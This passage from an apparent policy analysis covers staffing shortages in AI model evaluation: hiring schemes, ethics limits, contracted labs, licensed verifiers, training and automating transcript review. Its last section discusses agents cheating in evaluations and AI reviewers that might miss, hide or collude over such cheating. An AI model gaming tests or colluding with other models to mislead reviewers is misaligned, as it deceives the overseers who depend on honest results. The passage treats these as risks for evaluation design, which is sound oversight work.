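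Through the US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management recruits 1,000 people at a time for technical jobs at federal agencies that last one or two years. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, which shows that many people will at least consider such a job. But expressing interest takes little effort, and most of these people have probably never evaluated an AI model. The agencies also have to pay the recruits. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to provide $50 million to cover a third of their salaries, but CAISI would still have to find about $100,000 a year for each recruit.

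Engineers on short terms spend much of their time getting up to speed. If a new evaluation engineer needs six months to become fully useful, a one-year term leaves six productive months and a four-year term leaves 42. A team of 30 on two-year terms would have to replace 15 people a year to stay the same size, compared with seven or eight on four-year terms. Turnover does have one advantage, because elicitation skills go out of date quickly and people arriving from AI companies bring recent knowledge.

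The ethics rules reduce that advantage. Because of the one-year restriction on work involving a former employer, an OpenAI engineer on a one-year tour might never test an OpenAI model. The conflict-of-interest law also covers companies with which an employee is negotiating a job, so an evaluator who spends her last three months in talks with Anthropic would have to stop working on Anthropic's models. Even before talks begin, evaluators who hope to work for a company soon have a reason to judge its models leniently.

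Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, nonprofits and some research centres can lend staff to a federal agency and share the cost. AI companies cannot lend staff this way, so the America First Policy Institute wants to expand a Pentagon exchange scheme that accepts people from private firms. IFP regards loans as a stopgap that would not be enough even for its limited centre. Loans from one evaluator to another, such as from METR to CAISI, would not increase the number of evaluators in the country.

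In December 2025 CAISI invited experts to join as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits, but it does not appear to have published how many joined. H.R. 9363 would also allow exchanges with similar institutes in friendly countries. An AISI engineer would already know much of the job, so an exchange is the quickest way to get a trained evaluator, though AISI would be without her until she returned. The draft does not specify whether a foreign visitor could see restricted material.

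The America First Policy Institute also suggests a part-time reserve, whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The institute had the Pentagon's use of AI in mind, and a reserve suits that work better than it suits testing AI models. The conflict-of-interest law treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, so a Google engineer in the reserve could not test Gemini and might also have to avoid testing its rivals. A university statistician with no stake in any AI company would be a much better candidate.

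The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would extend the government's power to hire technical experts but also require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Audits can show who pays a fellow and which tests the fellow worked on, but they are less likely to show that a fellow softened a conclusion with a future job in mind.

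### Contractors, shared tools and private verifiers

An institute that shares tools or buys services needs fewer engineers of its own. Inspect is the clearest success, because organisations that adopt it can spend their time on tasks and scaffolds rather than on building a framework. But a fault in Inspect could distort several organisations' results at once, and they might mistake the agreement between their results for confirmation.

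CAISI has tried to buy some of its infrastructure. Early in 2026, NIST looked for companies that could host open-weight models for the centre's tests, Hansen reported for MeriTalk. It wanted a supplier that could get a new model running quickly, handle sudden increases in use and keep none of the data. Evaluation engineers can hand over this routine work fairly safely, but CAISI would still need somebody who could tell when the supplier had set a model up wrongly.

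NIST's consortium of outside organisations has fewer visible results. It has about 280 members and a group for testing and evaluation, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or achievements. NIST planned to admit new members in the order they applied, provided they had relevant technical skills, which is a poor way to find the few people who can evaluate agents.

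A more ambitious idea is to move much of the work to a laboratory that the government funds and a contractor runs, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes such a laboratory for the Commerce Department. Its staff would not be civil servants, so it could hire faster and pay more than CAISI, and it could let researchers publish. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, and developers might release several generations of models in that time.

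The government would still need enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, as federal rules require of a sponsor, and the Federation of American Scientists expects CAISI to provide the oversight. If the laboratory hired CAISI's best engineers on higher salaries, CAISI would lose the people it needed to check its work. It is also hard to supervise a laboratory closely enough without micromanaging it. The Energy Department tightened supervision of its laboratories after criticism of how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

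The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give private evaluators a larger role by requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit to review by independent verification organisations. The government would license these verifiers and could withdraw a licence when their work "does not hold up in the field", in the words of the advocacy group Fathom. Fathom supports the bill because it thinks competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte.

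Licensing would relieve the government of some testing but increase the total demand for evaluators. It also relies on the government noticing bad work, preferably before a model causes harm. Suppose a verifier carries out 20 assessments a year, gets four of them wrong, and officials repeat three chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the faulty assessments is

1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18) = 0.51.

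Officials would miss all four about half the time. Repeating more assessments would make this less likely, but the government would need more evaluation engineers of its own.

### Training more people

The House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 in June for H.R. 9334, the Workforce for AI Trust Act. The bill would direct the National Science Foundation to support fellowships and training for people who build, evaluate and govern AI systems. NIST would draw up a national list of the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI jobs require. If the list described evaluation work separately, employers and colleges could at least use the same name for it, making vacancies and candidates easier to count.

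Private programmes already teach some of the skills evaluation engineers need. ARENA, an AI safety course in London, teaches participants to design evaluations and run them in Inspect, and MATS pairs trainees with experienced researchers. Neither appears to publish how many of its graduates took evaluator jobs rather than other AI safety jobs. Without that number, nobody can say what it costs to train one more evaluation engineer this way, or whether the graduates would have found such work anyway.

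More beginners would fill few of the current vacancies, because employers mostly want experienced people. A course can teach someone to write a scoring program in a few weeks, but it takes longer to learn to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a broken task. If each trainee needed a day a week of an experienced engineer's time, five trainees would take up the full working time of one of METR's 25 technical staff, and METR would get that time back only if the trainees stayed.

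Training looks more useful for people who already have some of the skills. A penetration tester needs to learn how models work and how to analyse results, and a cloud engineer needs to learn elicitation, but both can already build reliable systems. Paid placements inside an evaluator would suit them better than another introductory course, and would also give them practice in elicitation on the newest models.

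Philanthropists or companies could pay for such placements at CAISI if Congress passed the EPIC Act, which would create a charitable foundation to support NIST. IFP favours using the foundation to fund fellowships. It would be unwise to let AI companies fund fellows who test their models, even through a foundation.

### Letting AI do more of the work

Automation might reduce the shortage faster than recruitment can. AI agents can already write much of the code for tasks, scaffolds and scoring programs. The gain for a whole evaluation is smaller than the gain for coding, because the rest of the work doesn't speed up. If an engineer spends half her time on code and agents make that half five times as fast, her total output rises by a factor of

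1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.67.

For METR, that would be like having about 42 technical staff instead of 25. Even if coding took no time, the effective number of staff could not more than double unless agents also took over some of the remaining work.

Agents are good at producing variations on a task, but these add less information than the same number of independent tasks would. At the correlation of 0.5 used earlier for related tasks, 100 versions of one idea have a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, so they provide about as much information as two independent tasks. Evaluators need new ideas, and METR's 2026 experiment suggests that models are unlikely to supply them yet. METR also still needs people to attempt each new task.

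Using AI to review transcripts saves the most staff time. At ten minutes each, the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's study would take one person 1,065 hours to read, or about 27 working weeks. If the agent cheated in a tenth of them, roughly the rate AISI found in its hacking tests, an AI reviewer that caught 90% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs would leave people about 863 transcripts to read, which would take 144 hours. The reviewer would miss about 64 cheating runs.

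Those 64 runs would inflate the success rate by at most one percentage point, which is tolerable for many purposes. But the error rates are invented, and a real reviewer's mistakes might not be random. Models often don't describe their own cheating as wrong, so a model acting as reviewer may accept the same shortcuts. It might also share blind spots with the model under test, especially if the same company trained both. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so an evaluator would be rash to leave that decision to another model.

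Evaluators can reduce the risk by using a reviewer from a different developer and planting known examples of cheating to see how many it finds. They should also read some of the transcripts that the reviewer passed as clean. In the example above, a random sample of 300 would contain only three or four missed cases, so checking the reviewer properly also takes time. CAISI's December 2025 notice listed research on automated scoring among its planned work, which is a suitable job for a government measurement agency.

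An AI reviewer that hides what it finds is harder to deal with than one that makes mistakes. If models could recognise their own transcripts and were willing to protect one another, comparing several AI reviewers might give false reassurance. Evaluators would then need people to inspect a larger share of the runs, even as the runs became longer and harder to follow.

Automation will probably reduce the number of people needed for routine coding and first readings of transcripts. The shortage will last longer for engineers who can choose a meaningful test, contain a capable agent and tell whether an odd result comes from the model or the setup. Classified tests will be harder to automate because an institute must run any AI reviewer of secret transcripts on a system approved for secrets, and an engineer with a security clearance must still check its work.
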